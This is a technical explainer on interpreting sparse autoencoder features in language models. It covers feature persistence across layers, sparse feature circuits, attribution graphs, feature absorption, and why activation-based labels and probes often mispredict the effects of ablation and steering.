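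Some of this abruptness comes from the SAE rather than the model. The model's later layers receive the residual stream, not the SAE's list of active features, and the stream may change very little when a feature switches off. An experimenter who finds that a later feature switched off should therefore also report how much its score changed.

Thresholds also let a feature depend on a combination of earlier ones. If two earlier features each add 1.5 to a score with a threshold of 2, removing either switches the later feature off. If each adds 3, removing one leaves the later feature active but weaker.

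### Persistence across layers

When a feature is changed, the most obvious later feature to check for a response is one that detects the same thing. The residual stream carries directions forward, so SAEs trained separately on successive layers often learn near-copies of the same feature. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) looked for such copies in GPT-2 Small by correlating the activations of features at adjacent layers over 10 million tokens. They found a panic feature that recurred at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 between adjacent layers.

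One study counted a feature as passed on if its correlation with some feature at the next layer was at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. *Analyze Feature Flow* describes most residual-stream features as relatively unchanged across layers. The strict cutoff may explain most of the disagreement, since a feature whose highest correlation was 0.9 would count as having disappeared.

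More recent work has followed features across more layers. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) trains SAEs so that features at adjacent layers are easier to match. In GPT-2 Large, a feature for positive evaluations such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17. A feature for speech split into one for content and one for attribution, and a feature for local syntax gradually lost its successor.

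Balcells and colleagues also found patterns that resemble logic gates. In one that resembles an AND gate, a layer-2 feature for Estonia was almost never active unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for the Baltic region and one for place names, especially Estonian ones. This pattern would appear even if neither layer-1 feature affected the layer-2 feature, because any text about Estonia is also about the Baltic region.

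To test for causation, they zero-ablated earlier features, added back the reconstruction error and measured the average change in the later feature. Feature pairs with more similar activations showed larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak. They note that this test can miss a real cause if a "sibling" feature keeps the later one active.

### Measuring the response to an ablation

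Comparing decoder directions is a common way to match features between layers without running the model. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how well this method identifies causal links in Pythia-160M. They used separate SAEs for the residual stream after layer 7, the output of the layer-8 MLP, and the residual stream after layer 8. From these they assembled 262,735 triples, each with a layer-7 residual feature, an MLP feature, and a layer-8 residual feature whose activation the first two jointly predict.

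They then deleted the update feature from the MLP's output wherever it and the state feature were both active. In 38,125 triples (14.5%), the target's activation changed by at least two of its own standard deviations. In 88.0% of these strong cases, the decoder directions of the state and update features both had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target's. In 62.1%, both similarities were below 0.4.

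High similarity between the update and target directions was still informative, since 70.2% of triples with a similarity of at least 0.7 showed a strong effect. The miss rate at the 0.7 cutoff was also lower in Gemma-3-4B, at 53.6%, although Droste and colleagues ablated only the 30,000 top-ranked triples in that model.

These results show less about interactions between layers than they may appear to, because in Pythia no part of the model runs between deleting the update feature and encoding the stream after layer 8. The target's score therefore changes by exactly the direct term, and only the SAE's TopK rule can complicate the result. Decoder similarity fails as a predictor largely because the target's score is computed with its encoder direction, which may differ from its decoder direction. A fairer prediction from weights would use the dot product of the update feature's decoder direction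 and the target's encoder direction. The ablation also leaves the state feature in place, so it can't show that the two features act jointly.

In a smaller experiment that did involve the model's own computation, Droste and colleagues ablated state features and measured the MLP update features that followed. Of the 4,096 top-ranked pairs, 91.9% showed a strong effect, with a median of 40.6 standard deviations. A change of that size can be ordinary for a rarely active feature if the calculation includes the tokens where the feature is inactive, as the formula suggests. For example, a feature that is active on one token in 10,000, always at 5, would have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so switching it off would be a change of 100 standard deviations.

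### Sparse feature circuits

A circuit is a set of components, with the connections between them, that accounts for some behaviour. The sparse feature circuits of Marks and colleagues use SAE features as the components. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and the method has five steps:

1. Train SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. Each feature at each token position becomes a node, and so does each reconstruction error.
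2. Choose pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and an outcome, such as the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Use gradients to estimate how much the outcome would change if each node took its value from the other prompt. Average over many pairs and keep the nodes above a threshold.
4. Estimate the connections similarly. In its simplest form, the estimate multiplies the effect of the earlier node on the later one by the effect of the later node on the outcome.
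5. Ablate everything outside the circuit, by setting it to its average value, and see how much of the behaviour is left.

The last step gives the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F(C) = \frac{y(C) - y(\varnothing)}{y(M) - y(\varnothing)}$$

Here $y(M)$ is the average outcome for the full model, $y(\varnothing)$ is the outcome with every node ablated, and $y(C)$ is the outcome with only the circuit intact. If $y(M) = 5$, $y(\varnothing) = 1$ and $y(C) = 4$, the faithfulness is 0.75.

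Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on agreement, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Ablating only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated this performance, while the same effect required ablating hundreds of neurons. Marks and colleagues calculated faithfulness from layer 2 onward because the earliest features respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

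The comparison with neurons favors the features because a single error node is a whole vector and can carry far more information than a neuron. Marks and colleagues acknowledge this and report that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. Errors can be even larger in bigger models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the method with 425,984 GemmaScope features, and on its prompts the variance that the SAEs leave unexplained ranges from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

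Marks and colleagues examined by hand a circuit of 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause that modifies it, and later ones promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21. Faithfulness also evaluates only the choice of nodes, not the connections between them, because the ablation removes whole nodes. Testing a connection would require changing the earlier feature and checking whether the later one changes.

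### Attribution graphs

Between two residual-stream SAEs there is usually an MLP, whose response to an edit varies with the context. A transcoder avoids this difficulty by replacing the MLP. It reads the MLP's input and predicts its output through sparse features, so its features describe a step of computation rather than a state. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer version, in which a feature reads the stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

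$$z^{\ell} = \phi\big(h^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat m^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} z^{\ell'} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$$

In this formula, $h^{\ell}$ is the stream that enters the MLP and $\hat m^{\ell}$ is the MLP's predicted output. When 10 million features replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model, its top next-token prediction matched the original model's on half of the test prompts.

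To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the prediction errors back and freeze the attention patterns and normalization scales at their original values. The replacement then reproduces the model's output exactly on that prompt. It also makes one feature's direct influence on another linear, so every pair of active features has a definite connection strength:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

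The weight $w_{s \to t}$ is the sum of the effects along every path from $s$ to $t$ that runs through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads without passing through another feature. The later feature's score is the sum of its incoming connections plus any bias, and the feature is active if that score exceeds its threshold. The resulting attribution graph links the prompt's tokens to the output through these features. Researchers prune the graph because even short prompts can produce millions of connections.

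The graph describes the replacement model, so its connections are hypotheses about the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested them by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring the effect on later features. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

That correlation is probably a generous estimate, because they also kept attention frozen during the ablations, which they note nearly guarantees that the direct connections will be confirmed. The test therefore mainly shows whether effects continue through further features as predicted. One layer after an edit, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew substantially over later layers. An attribution graph is therefore more trustworthy for short chains of features than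 for long ones.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Anthropic's chatbot model Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the later features on the last-digit path weakened, but those for a sum near 92 stayed mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95.

### From Dallas to Austin

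Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a two-step question in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin".

If the model uses Texas as an intermediate step, replacing Texas with another state should change the answer to that state's capital. Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Texas features and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

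Replacing the Texas features with California features could switch later features on or off by moving their scores across a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later feature promotes "Sacramento" and has a threshold of 3. The capital features add 2 to its score, and the California features add another 2 when they are active. In the original prompt its score is 2, so it is inactive. After the replacement its score is 4, so it switches on and raises the logit of "Sacramento". A matching feature for "Austin" loses its input from the Texas features, so its score falls from 4 to 2 and it switches off.

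The change to "Sacramento" is much better evidence than a drop in the probability of "Austin", which almost any damage to the model might cause. California features could plausibly promote "California" or "Los Angeles" by themselves, but "Sacramento" suggests that later layers combined the new state with the request for a capital. A useful control would be to make the same replacement in a question about the state's largest city, where the answer should change from "Houston" to "Los Angeles".

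The result is weaker evidence of how strongly the model normally relies on this route because, as with the Eiffel Tower feature, the edits often have to push activations outside their natural range. Ameisen and colleagues say they often need negative multiples of a feature's activation to suppress it, and activations well above the usual range to introduce a new one. Ablating the Texas features at their ordinary strength and measuring each later feature in the chain would give better evidence.

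### Missing attention, errors and inactive features

Freezing attention hides any effect a feature has on which tokens the model attends to. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction of "Sally", but it doesn't explain the more interesting part, why the model attended to that word. This omission is serious for feature edits because Liu and Deng found that ablating some SAE features changed attention patterns a great deal. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

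Prediction errors also leave gaps in an attribution graph. An error has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so tracing backwards stops there. For one request to write malware, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features.

The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an edit can activate them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan would not show the "can't answer" features, but inhibiting the familiar-name features could activate them. One way to find them is to compare the graph with one for an invented name, such as "Michael Batkin".

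### Feature absorption

Sometimes a specific feature takes over cases that a more general feature should cover, which is called feature absorption. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature for American cities that is inactive for New York and Los Angeles because those cities have their own features. Sparsity encourages this. If "freezer" has its own feature, the SAE can include the general direction for appliances in that feature's decoder direction and leave the appliance feature off, using one active feature instead of two.

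Suppose the state for "freezer" contains $4\,d_{\text{appliance}} + 3\,d_{\text{freezer}}$, and the freezer feature has absorbed both parts. Ablating the appliance feature changes nothing at any later layer, because its activation is already zero. Ablating the freezer feature removes both parts, so later features that respond to appliances in general will also weaken. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that those features depend on freezers in particular.

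Absorption can also make a feature seem to disappear between layers. If the SAE at layer 11 absorbs the freezer cases and the one at layer 10 doesn't, the two appliance features will correlate less, even if the model's state hasn't changed. Balcells and colleagues checked whether features that disappeared were present in the next SAE's reconstruction error, and found no evidence that they were. But that check would miss absorption, because another feature would reconstruct the missing direction, so it wouldn't appear in the error.

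A related problem, feature splitting, divides one concept among many narrow features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. They group related features by hand and edit the group together, but acknowledge that this is laborious and probably loses information. In the Dallas example, if a Dallas feature had absorbed "in Texas", inhibiting even a complete group of Texas features would leave some information about Texas for later layers to use.

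## Do a feature's activations and label predict its causal effect?

Researchers usually choose a feature because it is active on the right kind of text, not because they have measured its effects. They label the feature, then edit it, expecting the edit to change whatever the label describes. This sometimes works, but a feature's activations are much better evidence of what it detects than of what editing it will do.

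### How features get their names

To label features, a researcher usually runs the model on a large collection of text, records where each feature is active and collects the passages with the highest activations, often with a few weaker ones. A second language model reads these passages and writes a short description of the feature, such as "references to cold storage". Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, call this method MaxAct.

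The usual checks on a feature's description also use only activations. In Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, a language model uses the description to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The description passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five.

Researchers can instead start from a behaviour, collect prompts on which the model shows it to different degrees, and look for features whose activations vary with the behaviour. They might use a correlation, the difference in average activation between two groups of prompts, a rank test or a linear probe (a regression that predicts the behaviour from activations).

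All of these methods depend on the text that the researcher has. Features that were never active in the recorded data are called "dead". Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled dead features from Gemma-2-2B and tried up to 1,600 prompts on each, built from the tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. They activated 62% of the sampled features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in the MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts were just a start-of-text marker and one token.

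### From "active when" to "causes"

The reasoning behind the practice goes roughly like this:

1. The feature is active when the text is about refrigeration and seldom otherwise.
2. When it is active, its decoder direction is part of the state that later layers read.
3. So later layers use that direction as their information about refrigeration.
4. So removing the feature will make the model write less about refrigeration, and amplifying it will make the model write more.

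The first two steps can be true while the third is false. Later layers might not use the direction and instead rely on another feature that is active on the same texts. They might also use it for something else, such as predicting what comes after the word "freezer" rather than promoting the word itself. The input and output scores of Arad and colleagues suggest that the features that detect a word are often not the ones that promote it.

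The fourth step can fail even if the third holds, because other features may carry the same information or the edit may be much stronger than the feature's natural activity.

### What observed activations leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that in general the record of a model's activations and outputs doesn't determine the effect of an edit, so better statistics can't always predict a feature's causal effect.

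An example with two coordinates shows why. Suppose that $x_1$ is the strength of a refrigeration feature, $x_2$ is the strength of a kitchen feature, and the two are equal in all the available text. Three models have the outcomes $y = x_1$, $y = x_2$ and $y = 2x_1 - x_2$, which are identical on every observed text. But if an experimenter adds 1 to $x_1$ and leaves $x_2$ alone, the outcome rises by 1 in the first model, 0 in the second and 2 in the third.

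No correlation, rank test or probe can distinguish the three models, since each uses only the observed states and outcomes. In the text, we see how the outcome changes when both coordinates move together, but the edit moves only one. More generally, if the average edit lies even partly outside the span of the differences between observed states, and nothing else restricts how the model might respond, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

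Guo and colleagues checked how often this condition holds in their data, which they divided into groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length. At the median, more than 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the span of the observed differences. Nearly any edit would lie outside that span, because no group had more than eleven prompts and the differences therefore spanned at most ten directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. A larger and more varied sample would cover more directions, but it may be hard to find text in which one feature varies while the features that usually activate with it stay fixed.

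Researchers with access to the model can get the missing information from its gradient. One backward pass shows how the outcome would respond to a small change in any direction, including directions in which the prompts never differ.

### Why a probe and an edit disagree

Guo and colleagues define an edit's attribution as its first-order effect, averaged over prompts:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(h)\cdot \nabla y(h)\big]$$

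Here $h$ contains the states at all token positions, $\Delta(h)$ is the edit, and $\nabla y(h)$ is the gradient of the outcome. For a single feature, this is the gradient approximation to the total effect (attribution patching), averaged over prompts.

The corresponding prediction from a probe is $\rho$. To get it, one fits a straight line to the outcome against the feature's score, $d_i \cdot h$ at the last position, and multiplies the slope $\beta$ by the average change that the edit makes to that score. The gap between the two predictions then splits exactly into three terms:

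$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

- The Stein residual $s$ arises when the outcome is a curved function of the state. The probe's line runs between prompts, and its slope can differ from the model's slope at each prompt.
- The omitted-variable term $c$ arises because other things change along with the feature in ordinary text, while the edit changes only the feature. It also covers edits at token positions that the probe doesn't read.
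- The edit–gradient covariance $e$ arises when the edit is larger on the prompts where the model is more sensitive to it. It is zero for steering by a fixed amount, but not usually for ablation, which removes more where the feature is more active.

Each term has a small example in which the other two are zero:

| Observed states | Outcome | Edit | Probe predicts | First-order effect | Non-zero term |
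|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ or $1$, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | $s = -2$ |
| $x_1 = x_2$, varying together | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | $c = 1$ |
| $0$ or $2$, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | $-0.5$ | $-1$ | $e = -0.5$ |

The middle row repeats the refrigeration and kitchen example. The probe reads $x_1$, which predicts the outcome perfectly, so it predicts that adding 1 to $x_1$ will raise the outcome by 1. The model uses only $x_2$, so the edit has no effect.

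The ablation example in the last row also shows a weakness of the gradient. Setting the state to 0 lowers the outcome from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is $-0.5$. The probe predicts this correctly, but the first-order estimate is twice as large as the true effect because the slope flattens as the state goes from 2 to 0.

### Predictions compared with real edits

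Guo and colleagues measured the gap using one residual-stream SAE in each of four models. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, finding antonyms, completing patterns from examples and doing simple arithmetic. The outcome was the log-probability of the correct answer, measured in standard deviations within each task. They selected features on about 7,000 prompts using FDFI, a statistical measure of each feature's importance for predicting the outcome, and ran the interventions on 1,755 other prompts.

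| | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected pairs of feature and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Median attribution, as a share of the probe coefficient | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Sign of ablation effect correct, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Sign of ablation effect correct, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Average error, gradient | 0.026 | 0.097 | 0.082 | 0.009 |
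| Average error, probe | 0.329 | 0.216 | 0.196 | 0.308 |
| Correlation with ablation effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| Correlation with ablation effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

The probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Noise in the probe could produce part of this, since each group had few prompts. But when Guo and colleagues simulated probes that differed from the attribution only by noise, all 20,000 simulated medians were larger than the observed one. The evidence is weaker for individual features, as the gap was statistically significant in 227 of 756 pairs.

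The sign comparison makes probes look worse than they are. The probe scores below the 50% expected from random guessing only because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe reads the last token, so it predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there, even if the ablation removes the feature from an earlier word. Among the 141 pairs whose probe coefficient and steering attribution were both clearly different from zero, only 27 had opposite signs.

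Averaging the feature's score over all positions almost eliminated the zero predictions. The averaged probes still overstated the ablation attribution, typically by a factor of 3 to 18. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, their sign differed from the attribution's in a third to a half of cases. The choice of position therefore doesn't fully explain the failure.

The gradient did much better, although its correlation with the measured ablation effects was only about 0.6 in the Gemma models, so it predicts the direction of an effect there more reliably than its size. For very small steering edits, the median ratio of measured effect to attribution was between 1.000 and 1.001. This mainly confirms that the gradient was calculated correctly, because those edits changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

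Gradient estimates become less accurate as the change to the state grows. When Guo and colleagues changed the state at the last position by the feature's maximum activation, the measured effect differed from the gradient estimate by more than half of that estimate for 4 to 24% of the FDFI-selected pairs, depending on the model. At five times the maximum, the same was true of 65 to 74%. The gradient is a sensible guide to the effects of ablation and weak steering, but not of steering as strong as Golden Gate Claude's, which was at least five times the maximum.

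### The Turkish example

Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. FDFI selected 39 features for this task and ranked feature 102779 first, but ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating feature 99439, which FDFI ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403, although the vector removed was a quarter as long. In standardized units, the gradient predicted an effect of 0.012 for feature 102779 and 0.224 for feature 99439, and the measured effects were 0.015 and 0.201.

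A plausible reason for feature 102779's high rank is how FDFI handles correlated features. It converts their activations into uncorrelated coordinates, scores those, and distributes the scores among the original features. A feature can therefore score higher because it varies with others that predict the answer.

The example is stronger evidence against this ranking than against probes. Feature 99439 had a probe coefficient of −0.091, about 25 times the size of the other feature's. Its negative sign also fits the result, since removing a feature that accompanies lower probabilities should raise the probability. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their aggregate results, and their rule required the gradient-based selection to have done better. The example therefore illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is. On two other prompts from the task, the same ablation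 had smaller effects, raising "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629.

Guo and colleagues also tested how often each measure identified the selected feature with the strongest response to steering, across 28 combinations of model and task. When they steered by one standard deviation of the feature's score, the attribution identified that feature in all 28 cases, the FDFI statistic in 4 and the probe coefficient in 2. A random choice would be correct in about 3. When they steered by five times the maximum activation, the attribution was correct in only 5.

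### A label tested at several strengths

A label can also predict an edit's effect at one strength but not at another. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found an example while studying how small chatbots answer introspective questions. They gave Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B twenty questions such as "what fascinates you?" and twenty practical requests. They ranked features by how much more active the features were in answers with the model's typical introspective vocabulary than in the other answers.

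Feature 26221 in layer 20 of Qwen ranked highly. It was most active on sentences such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions", so they labelled it "AI self-disclaimer". If the label described the feature's effect, suppressing it should make disclaimers rarer and amplifying it should keep them common. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered with it on eight questions about the model's identity, with twelve answers to each at every strength:

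| Coefficient | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Suppressing the feature removed the disclaimers, as its label predicts, but amplifying it removed them too. At +500 the model often described itself as deep in contemplation instead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an "activation regime", the conditions under which the feature is normally active, rather than what the direction changes.

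This evidence is weaker because steering degraded the text. At +500, only 12 of the 96 answers were free of repeated phrases and reasonably varied in vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. The result also did not meet the preregistered criterion for a switch from one coherent style to another.

They consider Gemma the clean case. At a coefficient of −200, a Gemma feature with a similar label lowered the disclaimer rate from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers in a collective "we" from 6% to 100%. The text was about as varied as normal. The label predicts fewer disclaimers at a negative coefficient, but a label based on activating texts could hardly have predicted the collective style that replaced them.

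Other features had simpler effects. When Qwen feature 22082, labelled "humans creating art", was steered, philosophical vocabulary appeared in 0% of answers at a steering strength of −1000 and 99% at +500, compared with 50% without steering. In Llama, suppressing a feature labelled for encyclopedic talk about AI capabilities reduced the share of introspective answers containing the typical vocabulary from 97% to 40%. Amplifying it put that vocabulary into 50 to 80% of recipes and other practical answers, most of which remained coherent.

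So a label from activating texts can predict the effect of steering well, but how often it misleads is unknown. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked Qwen features and found no further switch, but Qwen's text had usually already broken down at the strengths where a switch might appear. They also took their labels from their own collection of answers, and a broader collection might have shown that feature 26221 is also active on contemplative text.

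### Describing features by what they change

One response to these failures is to describe a feature by its outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two ways to do this. VocabProj gives a language model the 50 highest and 50 lowest tokens in the feature's vocabulary projection and asks for a description. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high activation on 32 short random texts, averages the change in each token's logit, and bases the description on the 20 tokens whose logits rose most and the 20 whose logits fell most.

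To compare the descriptions, they clamped the feature while the model continued prompts such as "I think", and did the same with two random features. A judge model then had to pick the set of texts that matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2-2B, the success rates were:

| Description based on | Judge picks the right texts |
|---|---|
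| Top-activating texts (MaxAct) | 49.2% |
| Vocabulary projection (VocabProj) | 56.5% |
| Measured logit changes (TokenChange) | 54.9% |

The 95% margin on each figure is about 2 points, so the modest gain of 6 to 7 points is probably real. The test was fairly easy, because a description only had to fit better than two random alternatives, yet even the best method failed more than 40% of the time. VocabProj did worse in early layers, as expected, because the link between projection and effect is weaker there. MaxAct descriptions usually predicted better which inputs activate the feature.

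Combining activating texts with output tokens gave the best descriptions overall. In Gemma, this improved scores on both tests by 6 to 10% over the best single method. For example, one feature was active on sentences about competition in business, and amplifying it promoted the idea of war. Together, these observations suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither suggests alone.

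Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions by hand for 100 features. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features, described complementary aspects for 23%, and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 23%, the VocabProj description was a more general version of the MaxAct one. Because this comparison used descriptions that had passed both tests, it probably overstates how often the two agree.

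An output-based description can also miss some of a feature's effects. TokenChange measures a feature at one high activation, so it would miss a change in style that appears only at another strength. It also averages over unrelated texts, which hides differences between contexts, even though a feature's effect can vary a lot from prompt to prompt.

### What activations are good for

Activation evidence is still a good way to find candidates. MaxAct descriptions scored 49%, compared with 33% for guessing, so knowing when a feature is active gives some information about what it does. The narrative features that Liu and colleagues selected by correlation also mattered most, as a set, for the texts they were expected to matter for.

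A good activation statistic may predict a feature's effect almost as well as the gradient does. Guo and colleagues ablated sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts and measured the average change in the answer's log-probability. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the FDFI sets in 23, but the confidence interval for that difference included zero, and in Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect. The comparison also favours the attribution sets because Guo and colleagues chose them to produce a large effect on this outcome, which isn't always the aim of an intervention.

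The main reason to start with activations is that an attribution scores a feature for a chosen outcome but doesn't show what the feature represents. The features with the largest attributions for "Turkish" might affect the answer by changing the format or the model's general confidence. A researcher studying how the model represents languages would do better to shortlist features that are active on languages, rank them by attribution for the planned edit, and then make that edit at full strength on new prompts.

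## Does a feature have the same effect in every context?

Removing the refrigeration feature subtracts the same direction from the residual stream in every context, scaled by the feature's activation. The effect on the logits can still differ from prompt to prompt, because later layers' outputs depend on the rest of the residual stream as well as on the edit.

### Why one direction can have opposite effects

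The cat and dog model from earlier can show this. Its later neuron adds to the "dog" direction, but only when the state's first coordinate exceeds 3. Adding (1, 0) to steer towards "cat" has these effects from two starting states:

| Starting state | Change in "cat" | Change in "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 4) | +0.289 | −0.107 |
| (3, 4) | −0.064 | +0.045 |

The edit is identical, but the two changes point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.97.

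In a real model, a feature's effect depends on the prompt because the prompt determines which MLP neurons are close to switching on and the size of the hidden state, which the final normalization divides by. Attention makes the effect vary more because it brings in content from the prompt, such as a word to be copied.

For a small edit, the logit change is about $\delta\, J(h)\, d_i$, where $J(h)$ is the matrix of derivatives introduced earlier. The effect is consistent across contexts only if $J(h)\,d_i$ points in the same direction for every $h$. Averaging $J(h)$ over contexts, as the Jacobian lens does, keeps only the part of the effect that the contexts share.

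### Comparing the effects

Hoang and colleagues measure this consistency with Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). They take up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, zero the feature in each and record the change in the logits relative to the unedited SAE reconstruction. They then scale each change to length 1, giving directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and average the cosine similarity over all pairs:

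$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always pushes the logits in the same direction. It is about 0 if the directions are unrelated, or if half the effects point one way and half point the opposite way. Because $C$ can't distinguish these last two cases, FEGA runs several tests in a fixed order and reports the first pattern that passes. The main requirements are below. Percentages are of the directions' total squared length.

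| Outcome | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| One direction | $C$ of at least 0.80, equivalent to an angle of about 37° between effects |
| One axis with two signs | One line accounts for 80%, with at least 15% of contexts on each side |
| Several directions | Two to four groups of contexts, each with $C$ of at least 0.70 |
| A few dimensions | 2, 3, 4 or 8 dimensions account for 90% |
| An average direction plus variation | 2 to 4 dimensions account for 80% of the variation around the average |
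| Diffuse | None of the above, with effects spread over many dimensions |

A feature has "undefined" geometry if it fails these tests and doesn't meet the conditions for "diffuse" or another fallback label. Features with fewer than eight usable contexts get no geometry label.

Hoang and colleagues applied FEGA to three SAEs after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with 65,536 features. One uses ReLU, one uses TopK, and the third is a Matryoshka BatchTopK SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of increasing size.

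### Features for operations

They expected the consistency of a feature's effect across contexts to depend on the feature's role. "Value-like" features relate to stored information, such as the fact that Paris is in France. "Pointer-like" features relate to an operation, such as copying, that the model performs on whatever the prompt contains. The names come from programming, where a pointer holds a value's location rather than the value itself.

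To find features for operations, they used four tasks:

- **Copying:** a sequence of random words starts to repeat, and the model has to give the word that came next the first time.
- **Word content:** the prompt assigns a label to each set of trigger words, and the model has to spot a set among distractors and give its label.
- **PrOntoQA:** the model applies a rule about invented categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin", to a new name.
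- **Translation:** examples in the prompt establish the two languages, and the model translates another word. This task also needs stored vocabulary, so Hoang and colleagues treat it as mixed.

Each task had 50,000 examples from 1,000 prompt families, and the model answered every example correctly. A feature qualified if it was active at the final token in at least 90% of all examples, and if at least 90% of the families each had it active there in at least 90% of their examples. Depending on the task and SAE, between 4 and 78 features qualified.

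The first figure in each cell is the accuracy after removing all the features in a set at once, down from 100%. The figure in brackets is the average for 20 control sets of the same size, matched on how often and how strongly their features were active.

| Task | ReLU | TopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7% (98.3%) | 65.1% (95.7%) | 64.3% (95.8%) |
| Word content | 76.5% (93.4%) | 18.4% (93.6%) | 19.9% (94.7%) |
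| PrOntoQA | 71.3% (94.4%) | 47.1% (95.7%) | 17.9% (92.1%) |
| Translation | 89.9% (98.7%) | 72.9% (98.2%) | 66.0% (97.5%) |

In the word-content task, removing 9 TopK features cut accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% when control features were removed. The controls can't have been perfectly matched for how often they were active, since most features active that often would also have met the criteria for removal, but it is hard to attribute a 75-point gap to this mismatch.

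Individual features seldom had consistent effects, though. Of the 239 selections, 159 had undefined geometry, 74 were diffuse, 3 varied within a few dimensions and only 3 had a single direction. Some features are counted more than once because they qualified for more than one task. For example, four of the five TopK features for copying also qualified for word content.

The features could still have a stable function, since copying different words should change different logits. Suppose that removing a feature always lowers the correct word's logit by 2, whether that word is "enlarged" or "find". Its $C$ could be close to zero even though it contributes consistently to copying. An experimenter could test for this by measuring the change in the correct answer's logit, relative to the average logit, in each prompt and checking how much it varies.

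The selection rule also made varied effects more likely. A feature had to be active across thousands of examples with many different answers, which excluded any feature specific to one answer.

### Changing one fact about a city

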